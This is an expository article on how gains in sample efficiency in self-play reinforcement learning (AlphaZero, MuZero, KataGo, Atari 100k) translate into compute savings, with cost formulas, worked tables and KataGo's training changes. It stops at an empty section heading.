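# Sample-efficiency gains in self-play and simulated-environment reinforcement learning, and what they are worth in compute

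## Samples, self-play and simulated environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards rather than by copying correct answers. The agent takes an action, its environment responds, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to earn more reward. Researchers have long favoured computer games as environments because games keep score and are easy to restart. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the modern work to two advances: a randomised look-ahead search that made Go programs much stronger from 2006, and a neural network that learned Atari video games from screen pixels in 2013. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined them and beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

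Reinforcement-learning systems of this kind generate their own training data by playing against themselves (self-play) or acting in a simulator, and the early ones needed a lot of it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, played 21 million games of Go against itself in a single training run. Later systems reach a given level with far less data, and their designers often report the saving as a single multiple. That multiple may refer to recorded experience or to computation, and a method can reduce one while increasing the other.

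### One Atari game and one game of Go

Breakout is an Atari 2600 game in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) connected a neural network to an emulator, a program that reproduces the console, and gave it roughly what a human player gets: the picture, the score and the set of possible actions. The agent picks an action, and the emulator advances the game and returns a new picture and a *reward* equal to the change in the score. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act. To represent it, the network received the last four frames together, because a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. An *episode* is one game from start to finish.

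A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. The agent therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.997, a setting from later Atari systems, a point scored 1,000 steps from now counts for about 5% of a point scored immediately.

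A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected return if play continues from that state under a given policy. When the ball is dropping and the paddle is on the far side of the screen, the value has already fallen, although the score has not changed.

In Go, the state is the board position, an action is placing a stone on one of 361 points or passing, and an episode is one game. The reward is zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each game therefore yields only one result to learn from, and the value of a position is a forecast of that result.

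In both games, an *environment step* is one action and the environment's response to it, and a *sample* is a step that the system records and trains on.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a network with random weights $\theta$. For a position $s$, the network computes $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of move probabilities and $v$ is an estimate of the final result. The parts that produce $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are called the policy network and the value network, respectively, though in AlphaZero they share most of their layers.

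Before each move the program searches ahead. The search yields a second distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because it rests on hundreds of examined continuations. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game now has a $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and a $z$ attached, and the network trains to predict both by minimising

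$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises errors in predicting the result. The logarithmic term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ matches $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ discourages large weights. The updated network then guides the search in the next games. It has learned part of what the earlier searches found, so the new searches start from better estimates and find stronger moves.

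For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 34 hours and 700,000 network updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. They used 5,000 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The previous version, AlphaGo Zero, used a new network for self-play only after it beat the old one by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped that test and always plays with the latest weights.

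### How the search chooses

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. A *playout*, called a simulation in the AlphaZero and MuZero papers, is one pass that adds a position to the tree.

1. Selection: start at the root and follow, at each position, the move with the highest selection score, until the path leaves the tree.
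2. Expansion: add the new position and run the network on it once, to get its move probabilities and its value.
3. Backup: carry that value back to the root, updating the average value and the visit count of every move on the path.

The selection score goes by the name PUCT. The simplest version stands in Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which describes the Go program KataGo. Among the children $c$ of a position, meaning the positions one move on, the search takes the one that maximises

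$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined below $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through it. The sum runs over all children $c'$ of the same position. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, 1.1 in KataGo, sets how much weight exploration gets relative to what the search has found so far.

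Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has spent 100 playouts on them:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $V$ | Exploration term | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.095 | 0.645 |
| B | 0.25 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.138 | 0.638 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.675 |

The next playout goes to C, even though it has the worst average, because one visit gives little evidence of a move's value. If C's average stays at 0.40 after that, its score drops to 0.584 and the search goes back to A. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, lets the exploration constant grow with the number of visits. Over 800 playouts the constant rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29, so the simple formula describes both systems reasonably well.

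During training, AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives low probability. After 800 playouts, it computes $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from the visit counts, so a move with 400 visits gets probability 0.5. Each playout takes about one network evaluation, so each recorded move takes about 800.

### Simulators, stored experience and old data

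A simulator computes what follows an action. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game serve as the simulator, both on the real board and inside the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules within the search tree: working out the position after a move, excluding illegal moves, and recognising a finished game. Only moves on the real board count as samples, although the search simulates hundreds of times as many. MuZero replaces the rules in its search with a learned model, a network that predicts what follows an action, and needs the real environment only when it actually moves.

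Most such systems keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and draw training examples from it. The buffer of Mnih and colleagues held the last million frames, and each network update used 32 examples picked at random. Each step can be used in many updates, which saves data. Random drawing also breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, which are poor training material in order, and it keeps the agent's latest behavior from dominating the training data. Otherwise, an agent that currently prefers to go left would train almost entirely on examples from the left-hand side of the screen. MuZero's buffers were far larger, holding the most recent million games for each board game and 125,000 sequences of 200 moves for each Atari game.

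Learning is *on-policy* when the data comes from the current version of the agent, and *off-policy* when it comes from an older or different version. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, learned on-policy from its self-play games. A system with a replay buffer learns from off-policy data, because its weights have changed since the samples were stored. Q-learning, the method Mnih and colleagues used, is built for this, as it estimates the return of the best action regardless of what the agent did. Earlier researchers had seen neural networks diverge under off-policy training, but Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in their own runs. In AlphaZero and its relatives, old data is a problem because the stored $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$ come from a weaker network's search and play.

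### Measuring performance and efficiency

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines an algorithm's *sample efficiency* as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of samples it needs to reach a given performance on a given task. *Compute efficiency* is likewise $1/C$, where $C$ is the total computation needed. Suppose agent X reaches the target performance in Breakout after 1,000,000 steps and 10 hours on one GPU, and agent Y reaches it after 100,000 steps and 40 hours on the same GPU. Y has ten times the sample efficiency of X and a quarter of its compute efficiency.

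Both definitions hold performance fixed because score gains are hard to compare across games. Reaching the same result with half as many samples has a clear meaning, but doubling the score may be a minor improvement in one game and a major one in another. The choice of performance level still matters. Dorner estimated that sample efficiency on Atari doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older agent's score served as the target.

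For Atari the usual scale is the *human-normalised score*:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On the human-normalized scale, 0 is random play and 1, or 100%, is the level of a human tester. In Breakout, random play scores 1.72, the tester 30.47 and MuZero 864, or 2,999%. The scale can inflate scores in games where the tester barely beat random play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, that gap is only 2.15 points, so MuZero's score of 23.94 becomes 1,976%. A few games like this can greatly raise the mean, so papers also report the median. MuZero's mean over 57 games was 4,999% and its median was 2,041%.

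Board games use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. In the form that Schrittwieser and colleagues give, with $e(a)$ the rating of player $a$,

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e(b)-e(a))/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. (The AlphaZero preprint has $e$ in place of 10 in the Elo formula, which would make a 400-point lead mean winning only 73% of the time.) An Elo figure also depends on how much the players can search per move. AlphaZero's ratings came from games at one second a move, and MuZero's came from games at 800 playouts a move.

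### Atari 100k and its units

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) set the budget for the benchmark now called *Atari 100k*, which allows 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. The benchmark became a standard test for agents that must learn from little data, such as EfficientZero. An agent normally acts on every fourth video frame and the emulator repeats the action in between, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, which the literature rounds to two hours. Evaluation rules commonly cap an Atari episode at 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, so the budget for each game covers fewer than four full-length episodes.

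The factor of four is a convention. Mnih and colleagues adopted it because running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action, so the agent could play about four times as many games in the same time. In Space Invaders the agent had to act on every third frame instead, because the blinking lasers became invisible at four. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work in which skips of up to 180 frames raised the score in some games.

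Older Atari research typically allowed 200 million frames per game, which is about 926 hours, or 38.6 days, at 60 frames per second. Dorner mistakenly prints "38.6 hours", though his conversion of 90 billion frames into 47.6 years in the same sentence is correct. Mixing up frames and steps causes a worse error. The "200 million" counts frames, while the benchmark's "100k" counts steps of four frames each, so the benchmark's budget is 500 times smaller, not 2,000.

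Saving samples does not always save compute, even when a computer generates the data. Hours of play are a poor guide to the compute used in training: MuZero's 20 billion frames per game amount to more than ten years of play, but its training took 12 hours. SimPLe, the agent of Kaiser and colleagues, took only about 100,000 steps in the real game but 15.2 million in a learned model of it, or about 150 simulated steps for each real one. The steps it saved were in an emulator that takes very little compute to run. The same trade would be well worth making for a robot, whose samples take real time and wear out parts. In self-play, each recorded move requires a search, so a system that needs fewer games should take less compute to train, unless extra work per game cancels the saving. Wu claims a fiftyfold reduction in computation itself for KataGo, while many other headline figures cover only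 samples.

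## Working out what a training run spends on making data

How much compute a saving in samples is worth depends on how a run divides its computation between playing and learning. For a system that plays, searches and trains on the results, the total cost is approximately

$$C = S\,(e + n f) + U B\,t + R\,n f$$

The first term is the compute used to make data, and the second is the compute used to train on it. The third applies only to systems that search stored positions again to get better training targets.

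| Symbol | Meaning | AlphaZero's Go run |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | environment steps | about 3 billion moves (estimated below) |
| $e$ | simulator's cost per step | applying the rules of Go: negligible |
| $n$ | playouts per move | 800 |
| $f$ | cost of one network evaluation | one pass through 20 residual blocks (groups of layers) |
| $U$ | network updates | 700,000 |
| $B$ | batch size (positions per update) | 4,096 |
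| $t$ | cost of training on one position | at least $3f$ |
| $R$ | stored positions searched again | 0 |

The costs $e$, $f$ and $t$ can be in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars, provided that all three use the same unit.

### Filling in the terms

$S$ counts every move the system plays, including moves that some systems never record for training, because those moves also need computation. The replay ratio is $U/S$, and the system trains on each step $UB/S$ times on average. KataGo drew 954 million training examples from 241 million recorded positions, so it used each recorded position about four times.

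The number of playouts only approximates the number of network evaluations. Many programs keep the relevant part of the search tree after a move, and some also store the network's outputs in case the same position recurs. To estimate the compute used by ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, Wu multiplied the number of moves by 1,600 playouts and subtracted 20% for stored evaluations. That discount does not apply to every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) found that stored evaluations supplied under 1% of the total in its chess program, and that turning off the storage made self-play slightly faster.

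Wu takes $f$, the compute per evaluation, to be proportional to $bc^2$, where $b$ is the number of blocks and $c$ is the number of channels, or the width of each layer. By that rule, KataGo's final network, with 20 blocks of 256 channels, used about 24 times as much compute per evaluation as its first, with 6 blocks of 96. When networks are closer in size, the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to their relative speed. Braun timed 12-block networks of various widths on one GPU. By the same rule, the 112-channel network should have been 31% faster than the 128-channel one, but it was 7% slower.

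Training on a position takes more compute than evaluating it, because the program runs the network forward, works backwards through it to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an article on Google's TPUs, calls the forward pass "less than a third of the story" in training, so $3f$ is a reasonable minimum for $t$. The multiple is larger in MuZero, because each training example starts from one position and runs the learned model five steps ahead, with errors to correct at every step.

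### Two budgets

The number of moves AlphaZero played in training can be estimated from figures that Silver and colleagues report. A search in Go took 200 milliseconds. If each of the 5,000 self-play TPUs ran one search at a time for 34 hours, they played about 3.1 billion moves, or 146 per game. The same calculation gives 92 moves per game for chess and 113 for shogi (Japanese chess), counting each player's moves separately. All three are believable game lengths, so the assumption of one search at a time per TPU is probably not far off.

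At 800 playouts a move, self-play then took about 2.4 trillion network evaluations. The learner trained on $UB$ = 2.9 billion positions. At $3f$ each, that is equivalent to 8.6 billion evaluations. By this count, well over 99% of the computation went into self-play.

Braun's run is much smaller. He trained a chess program from random weights for 60 hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs, at a cost of $43.20. The program stored 209 million positions, and Braun assumes an average of 500 new playouts for each, or about 105 billion playouts. The learner processed 837 million training examples. With $t = 3f$, playing accounts for 97.7% of the total.

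Timings give a different result. Braun reports median training speeds of 17,000 examples a second for the first network and 11,200 for the larger one that replaced it. At those speeds, the learner ran for about 17 of the 60 hours. Half of the self-play processes kept running on the same GPUs during those hours, and in a separate benchmark this slowed the learner to about two-thirds of its full speed. The learner therefore used roughly 11 hours' worth of the machine, or 19%, which leaves at most 81% for self-play.

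One training example took about as much machine time as 30 playouts, ten times what the count of arithmetic operations suggests. Much of the gap arises because the program ran most of its network in eight-bit arithmetic during play, using software built for fast evaluation, but trained it in 16-bit arithmetic with a general-purpose library. Both figures are correct, but someone paying for machines by the hour needs the one based on machine time.

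### DeepMind's hardware splits

Where neither counts nor timings are available, the number of chips on each side gives a rough figure. The *generation share*, $g$, is the fraction of a run's compute that goes into making data:

$$g = \frac{S\,(e + n f)}{C}$$

| Run | Chips for self-play | Chips for training | $g$ by chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, each board game | 5,000 | 64 | 0.987 |
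| MuZero, each board game | 1,000 | 16 | 0.984 |
| MuZero, each Atari game | 32 | 8 | 0.800 |

Schrittwieser and colleagues give two reasons for the lower share in Atari. The search used 50 playouts per move instead of 800, because Atari offers at most 18 actions, and the playouts took little compute relative to the rest of the network. MuZero first runs a large *representation* network, which reduces the recent 96 × 96 pictures to a 6 × 6 grid of numbers, and each playout works only on that grid. The representation network runs once per move, however many playouts follow. It also runs once per training example, but training requires a backward pass through it as well.

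MuZero's published totals provide a check on this. For each Atari game, MuZero took 5 billion steps and trained on a million batches of 1,024 examples. If all 40 chips were busy throughout, training on one example took about 1.2 times as much chip time as generating one move with its 50 playouts.

Chip counts only approximate compute, and AlphaZero's are harder to interpret than MuZero's. AlphaZero's self-play ran on first-generation TPUs and its training on second-generation ones. The article on Google's TPUs describes the first generation as a chip for running networks and the second as a chip for training them, so the two counts are in different units. The AlphaZero preprint reports 64 second-generation TPUs, but VentureBeat reports 16, which would raise self-play's share to 0.997. MuZero used third-generation TPUs for both self-play and training, so its ratios are easier to trust.

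A chip can also sit idle. In one of Braun's tests, the machine had only 24 processor cores to prepare positions for its eight GPUs. More efficient preparation raised the search rate from 215,000 to 496,000 playouts a second with the same number of GPUs.

Some work fits none of the three terms. After its first two days, KataGo used 24 GPUs for self-play, one or two for training, and two for test matches that decided whether a new network was good enough to replace the current one. Self-play had 86% to 89% of the GPUs, depending on whether KataGo was training one network or two. Wu's main comparison of KataGo with other Go programs counts only the evaluations made in self-play. That count is a fair stand-in for total compute when self-play uses most of it, but it would be misleading for a system that uses most of its compute for training.

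### What a tenfold cut in samples saves

Suppose a new method reaches the same performance with $k$ times fewer samples, while the cost per sample and the learner's total work stay as they were. The old run cost $C$, of which $gC$ went into making data and $(1-g)C$ into everything else. The new run costs

$$C' = \frac{gC}{k} + (1-g)\,C$$

and the gain in compute efficiency is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \frac{1}{g/k + 1 - g}$$

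Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole program when only one part of it gets faster. The same calculation applies when a training run needs less self-play. For MuZero's board games, a tenfold cut in self-play would reduce the self-play chips from 1,000 to 100 and leave the 16 training chips unchanged. The total would fall from 1,016 to 116, a factor of 8.8. In Atari, it would fall from 40 to 11.2, a factor of 3.6.

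| Generation share | $k = 2$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 50$ | Limit as $k$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.984 (MuZero, board games) | 1.97 | 8.8 | 28 | 63.5 |
| 0.8 (MuZero, Atari) | 1.67 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.05 (assumed) | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The last row represents an agent that does no search and learns heavily from stored data. If it evaluates its network once per step, the emulator uses almost no compute, and $t = 3f$, then training on each step six or seven times brings the generation share down to 5%. For such an agent, a fiftyfold gain in sample efficiency can mean only a 5% gain in compute efficiency.

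The limit in the last column is $1/(1-g)$, so when $g$ is close to 1, a small error in $g$ changes the limit a lot. AlphaZero's limit is 79 with 64 training TPUs, but 314 with the 16 that VentureBeat gives. At $k = 10$ the difference is much smaller, with a gain of 9.0 for 64 TPUs and 9.7 for 16.

The choice of unit can matter more. If the learner's work in Braun's run were fixed, a tenfold cut in positions would reduce the run's total compute by a factor of 8.3 measured in arithmetic operations, but only about 3.7 measured in machine time. Anyone applying the formula to a published system therefore needs to know whether the generation share was calculated from operations, chips or hours.

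When self-play and training run at the same time, elapsed time depends on the slower of the two, and speeding up the other only leaves hardware idle. Braun tested a method that skipped about 14% of the planned playouts by stopping some searches early. It shortened each cycle of play and training by only about 3%, because most of the skipped work would have run while the learner was busy anyway. If self-play and training run on separate chips, a laboratory benefits from needing fewer samples only if it uses the spare self-play chips for other work.

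### When sample efficiency and compute efficiency coincide

Dividing the budget by the number of steps gives the full cost per step, including training:

$$\frac{C}{S} = (e + n f) + \frac{UB}{S}\,t + \frac{R}{S}\,n f$$

If a method needs $k$ times fewer steps and the total compute per step rises by a factor of $m$, compute efficiency improves by a factor of $k/m$. Sample efficiency and compute efficiency therefore improve equally when $m$ is 1. In a system that does not search old positions again, this requires that the compute needed to generate a sample, $e + nf$, does not rise, and that either generation uses most of the compute or the number of updates falls along with the number of samples.

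Braun's program allows four training examples for each newly stored position, so a block of 500 updates, at 2,048 examples each, has to wait for 256,000 new positions. Under this rule, a method that reached the same strength from a tenth of the positions would also make a tenth of the updates. The whole tenfold saving would therefore carry over to compute, whatever share of compute goes to generating positions.

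Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second version of their Atari agent MuZero, called MuZero Reanalyse, on 200 million frames per game instead of 20 billion. Each version made a million updates in 12 hours. With 80% of the original run's compute going to data generation, and the same compute per sample, the hundredfold cut in frames could reduce total compute by a factor of 4.8 at most. MuZero Reanalyse also repeats the search on stored positions, so the actual saving must be smaller. Its median human-normalised score was 731%, little more than a third of the original's.

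The compute spent on learning can also grow. If the agent with a generation share of 5% now needs a tenth as many samples because it trains on each one twenty times as often, it makes twice as many updates as before. Its compute is $0.005 + 2 \times 0.95$, or about 1.9 times the original, so it is ten times as sample-efficient but about half as compute-efficient.

Each sample takes more compute when the system searches longer for each move or uses a larger network. But longer searches also help an agent learn. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several versions of MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different number of playouts per move, and those with more playouts improved faster. Even six playouts, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. A move with 50 playouts takes roughly eight times as much search as a move with six, so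 where search uses most of the compute, the longer search reduces the total only if it cuts the number of steps needed by more than a factor of about eight.

Compute can also fall while the number of samples rises. Suppose MuZero's board-game version used 200 playouts per move instead of 800, but needed twice as many games to reach the same strength. Its sample efficiency would halve, but self-play would use half as much compute. If the learner's compute stayed the same, the whole run would use 51% of the original total. Wu used a related idea in KataGo, which plays most of its moves after a short search and so finishes more games with the same compute. Simulators that run on GPUs lower $e$ instead, which makes it practical to use more steps.

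Samples made with less search may also be worse for training. Braun tried a controller that predicted how much search each position needed and searched less on the easy ones, while keeping the average amount of search near a set level. On average, its results were slightly closer to those of very deep searches than the results from a uniform budget were. Yet programs trained this way ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones trained with fixed search. Almost 9% of positions had received only an eighth of the usual search. Braun suggests that the network learned little from the targets for these positions, because a search that short mostly returns what the network already predicts.

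## Making self-play cheaper: KataGo's changes to AlphaZero

KataGo keeps AlphaZero's self-play loop and also starts from random play. Wu changed how much search each move gets, how the network is built, what it learns to predict and how large it is at each stage of the run. He claims a fiftyfold reduction in computation "over comparable methods", measured against ELF OpenGo, not AlphaZero.

### The comparison with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

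| Run | Hardware | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | 26 to 27 V100 GPUs on average | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

The last two rows give the headline figure, a 53-fold reduction in GPU time (74 divided by 1.4). Both runs used the same model of GPU. AlphaZero's total is in TPU-years, so comparing it with KataGo's would require a conversion rate between TPUs and GPUs. That total is also uncertain. The figure of 41 TPU-years assumes three days on 5,000 TPUs, but the 34 hours given in the AlphaZero preprint would make it 19.

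GPU-years depend on how well each team used its hardware, so Wu also counted the network evaluations made in self-play, weighting each by the size of the network. By this measure, KataGo again used about 50 times less computation than ELF. If anything, the count overstates KataGo's computation, because Wu treated every evaluation as covering a full 19 × 19 board, and at least half of KataGo's games were played on smaller boards.

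The comparison also requires KataGo to have been as strong as ELF. Wu rated both from about 21,000 games at 1,600 playouts a move, which put KataGo's final network about 76 Elo points ahead. In three further matches of 400 games each, KataGo won 60% of games when both programs had 1,600 playouts a move, and 62% and 64% when they had equal time. The margin of error on each match was about 36 Elo points, so the lead over ELF is small but clear, though KataGo never played AlphaZero.

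The other opponent was Leela Zero, a replication of AlphaZero that ran for several years on computers across the internet. KataGo reached a given rating with about a tenth of Leela Zero's self-play compute. This estimate is rougher because some of Leela Zero's data had disappeared from the internet, and Wu had to interpolate the missing compute figures. He also left out the compute used to generate the ELF games that Leela Zero trained on, which understates Leela Zero's total. The ratings also favour Leela Zero because both programs were given the same number of playouts, even though Leela Zero's last networks had 40 blocks and KataGo's had 20. The gap looks wider than tenfold early in the run, but bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

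KataGo's whole run took 4.2 million games and 241 million recorded positions. AlphaZero played 21 million games, only five times as many, so much of KataGo's reduction in compute came from using less to play each game.

### Long searches for some moves, short ones for the rest

A self-play game of 200 moves yields 200 policy targets, one from each search, but only one game result to train the value network. Shorter searches would allow more games, and so more results, for the same compute. The first AlphaGo trained a decent value network on games with a single playout per move.

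The policy network learns little from short searches. Wu cites informal tests in Go in which the best search length for policy targets was not far from AlphaZero's 800 playouts. Any fixed number of playouts is therefore a compromise.

*Playout cap randomisation* avoids the compromise by drawing the length of the search at random for each move. With probability $p$ the program runs a full search of $N$ playouts, and otherwise a fast search of $n$. Only the positions with a full search go into the training data. In fast searches the program also turns off the random noise at the root, so that it plays as well as it can. For the first two days KataGo used $p = 0.25$, $N = 600$ and $n = 100$, which gives an average of

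$$pN + (1-p)\,n = 0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 100 = 225$$

playouts a move. The table compares this with two fixed caps, taking a fixed cap of 600 as the unit and assuming games of equal length.

| Scheme | Playouts per move | Game results per unit of compute | Policy targets per unit of compute | Playouts behind each target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 600 | 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| Fixed at 225 | 225 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 225 |
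| 600 or 100 at random | 225 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 600 |

For the same number of playouts, the random scheme produces 2.67 times as many game results as a fixed cap of 600, but two-thirds as many policy targets. Compared with a fixed cap of 225, it produces the same number of results and a quarter as many policy targets, but each target comes from a search nearly three times as long. After two days, KataGo switched to caps of 1,000 and 200 playouts, an average of 400. Compared with a fixed cap of 1,000, this produces 2.5 times as many results and 62.5% as many policy targets.

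The method saves compute by using less of it per step on average. A comparison that counted only environment steps would miss the gain or even show a loss, because KataGo plays four moves for every one it records. KataGo plays moves chosen by very short searches but never uses them as policy targets, unlike the controller that Braun tried in chess, which trained the network on such positions.

Wu ran the same program with fixed playout caps of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600, and the random scheme beat all five with equal self-play compute. The run at 600 overfitted badly for lack of data, so he doubled its store of recent positions. It probably still overfitted early on, and its strength jumped when a larger network replaced the smaller one.

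### Forced playouts and pruned targets

KataGo mixes noise into the probabilities at the root as AlphaZero does, with three parts network to one part noise. Wu noticed that the noise can still fail to uncover a good move. If the first evaluation of the move is poor, the search drops it before a deeper look can correct the mistake. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move at the root that has received at least one:

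$$n_{\text{forced}}(c) = \sqrt{k\,P(c)\sum_{c'} N(c')}$$

with $k = 2$ and $P(c)$ the probability after the noise. Take a move to which the noise has given a probability of 0.05. After 100 playouts at the root it must have at least 3.2, so it gets four. After 600 the minimum is 7.7, so it gets eight. The guaranteed share falls from 4% to 1.3% as the search goes on, because the minimum grows only with the square root of the total.

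Most noise moves are bad, however, and AlphaZero trains the policy network on the visit counts, so forced playouts alone would train the network to give bad moves more probability. *Policy target pruning* removes the forced playouts from the counts after the search. The program finds the move $c^*$ with the most playouts, then subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ playouts from every other move, as long as that move's selection score stays below the score of $c^*$. It keeps the estimated values fixed during the subtraction and drops any move left with a single playout.

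Suppose that in a search of 600 playouts the leading move has 500 of them, a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.55. Its selection score is 0.582. The noise move has eight playouts, a probability of 0.05 and a value of 0.20. Its score would be 0.537 with three playouts but 0.649 with two, which is above the leading move's score. Pruning therefore removes five playouts and leaves three, about what the ordinary selection rule would have given it. If the noise move's value were −0.30, pruning would cut it to one playout and then drop it. A move that turned out to be good keeps its playouts, because removing even one would raise its score above the leading move's.

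AlphaZero uses the same visit counts both to explore and to train the network. Pruning separates these two uses, so a designer can make the search explore more without making the training target worse. Wu reports that some changes to the selection formula improve play in matches but disrupt training unless something like pruning corrects the targets.

### Global pooling

A convolutional network computes each point's new values from a small neighbourhood, usually 3 × 3 points, so information crosses the board slowly. KataGo's first layer reaches two points in each direction, and each block adds two more. With six blocks, ordinary convolutions carry information 14 points, which is not enough to cross a 19 × 19 board, where opposite edges are 18 points apart.

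Some local decisions in Go depend on distant parts of the board. In a *ko*, two players could capture the same stone back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants the stone back must first make a threat somewhere else, so the value of the local fight depends on how many threats each side has. Wu also notes that in strategy games more widely, strong players choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind.

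KataGo adds *global pooling* layers, which summarise the whole board in one step. Each layer takes $c$ chosen channels and computes, for each one, the mean over the board, the mean scaled by the width of the board, and the maximum. A fully connected layer turns these $3c$ numbers into one value for each of the remaining channels, and the network adds that value to the channel at every point on the board. In the 20-block network, three blocks use global pooling, each pooling 64 of its 256 channels. The part of the network that suggests moves and the part that predicts the result also use pooling.

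Image-recognition networks already used similar layers. KataGo's layers add a little computation to each evaluation, which Wu's measure of compute omits because it counts only blocks and channels.

### Extra targets from the same games

Other changes leave self-play alone and draw more information from each recorded position. One is a second set of move probabilities, for the opponent's next move. The loss gains a term

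$$-0.15 \sum_{m} \rho(m)\,\log \hat{\rho}(m)$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy target from the following turn, and $\hat{\rho}$ is the network's prediction of it. KataGo uses this prediction only in training, to shape the layers that both predictions share. The idea came from Darkforest, an earlier Go program from Facebook that learned from human games.

The other additions concern the result. In Go the winner is whoever has more points, and a player scores the points that his or her stones occupy or surround at the end. A win is therefore a crude summary of who owns each of 361 points. KataGo predicts the owner of every point, with the loss

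$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2} \sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

where $b$ is the width of the board, $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, and $\hat{o}$ is the prediction.

It also predicts the final margin as a probability for each possible score:

$$-0.02 \sum_{x} p_s(x)\,\log \hat{p}_s(x) \;+\; 0.02 \sum_{x} \Big( \sum_{y<x} p_s(y) - \hat{p}_s(y) \Big)^{2}$$

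The first term depends only on the probability the network gives to the exact score. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so the penalty is smaller when the predicted score is closer to the true one. If the network puts all its probability on a score $k$ steps away from the true one, the second term is $0.02k$.

Wu explains the benefit with the example of a game lost because of a mistake in one corner. From the result alone, training can only lower the value of the whole position, and it takes many games to isolate the cause. The ownership target produces a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere, so the correction is concentrated in that corner. Wu concludes more generally that when a target is a sum or logical combination of smaller events, also predicting those events is likely to help. He did not tune the weights of these terms carefully because he could do only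 a few test runs.

Ownership and score can be recorded only if a game is played to the end, but AlphaZero and ELF stop games that one side has clearly lost. KataGo plays these games out with less search. If the losing side's estimated chance of winning, $p$, has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo reduces the number of playouts and records fewer of the positions. With $\lambda = p/0.05$, it records a position with probability $0.1 + 0.9\lambda$. The paper gives the number of playouts as $\lambda n + (1-\lambda)N$, but this would give the most hopeless positions the longest searches. The two caps must have been swapped, and the formula should be $\lambda N + (1-\lambda)n$. With the early caps and a 1% chance of winning, the corrected formula gives 200 playouts, and the recording probability is 28%.

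### Go knowledge and growing networks

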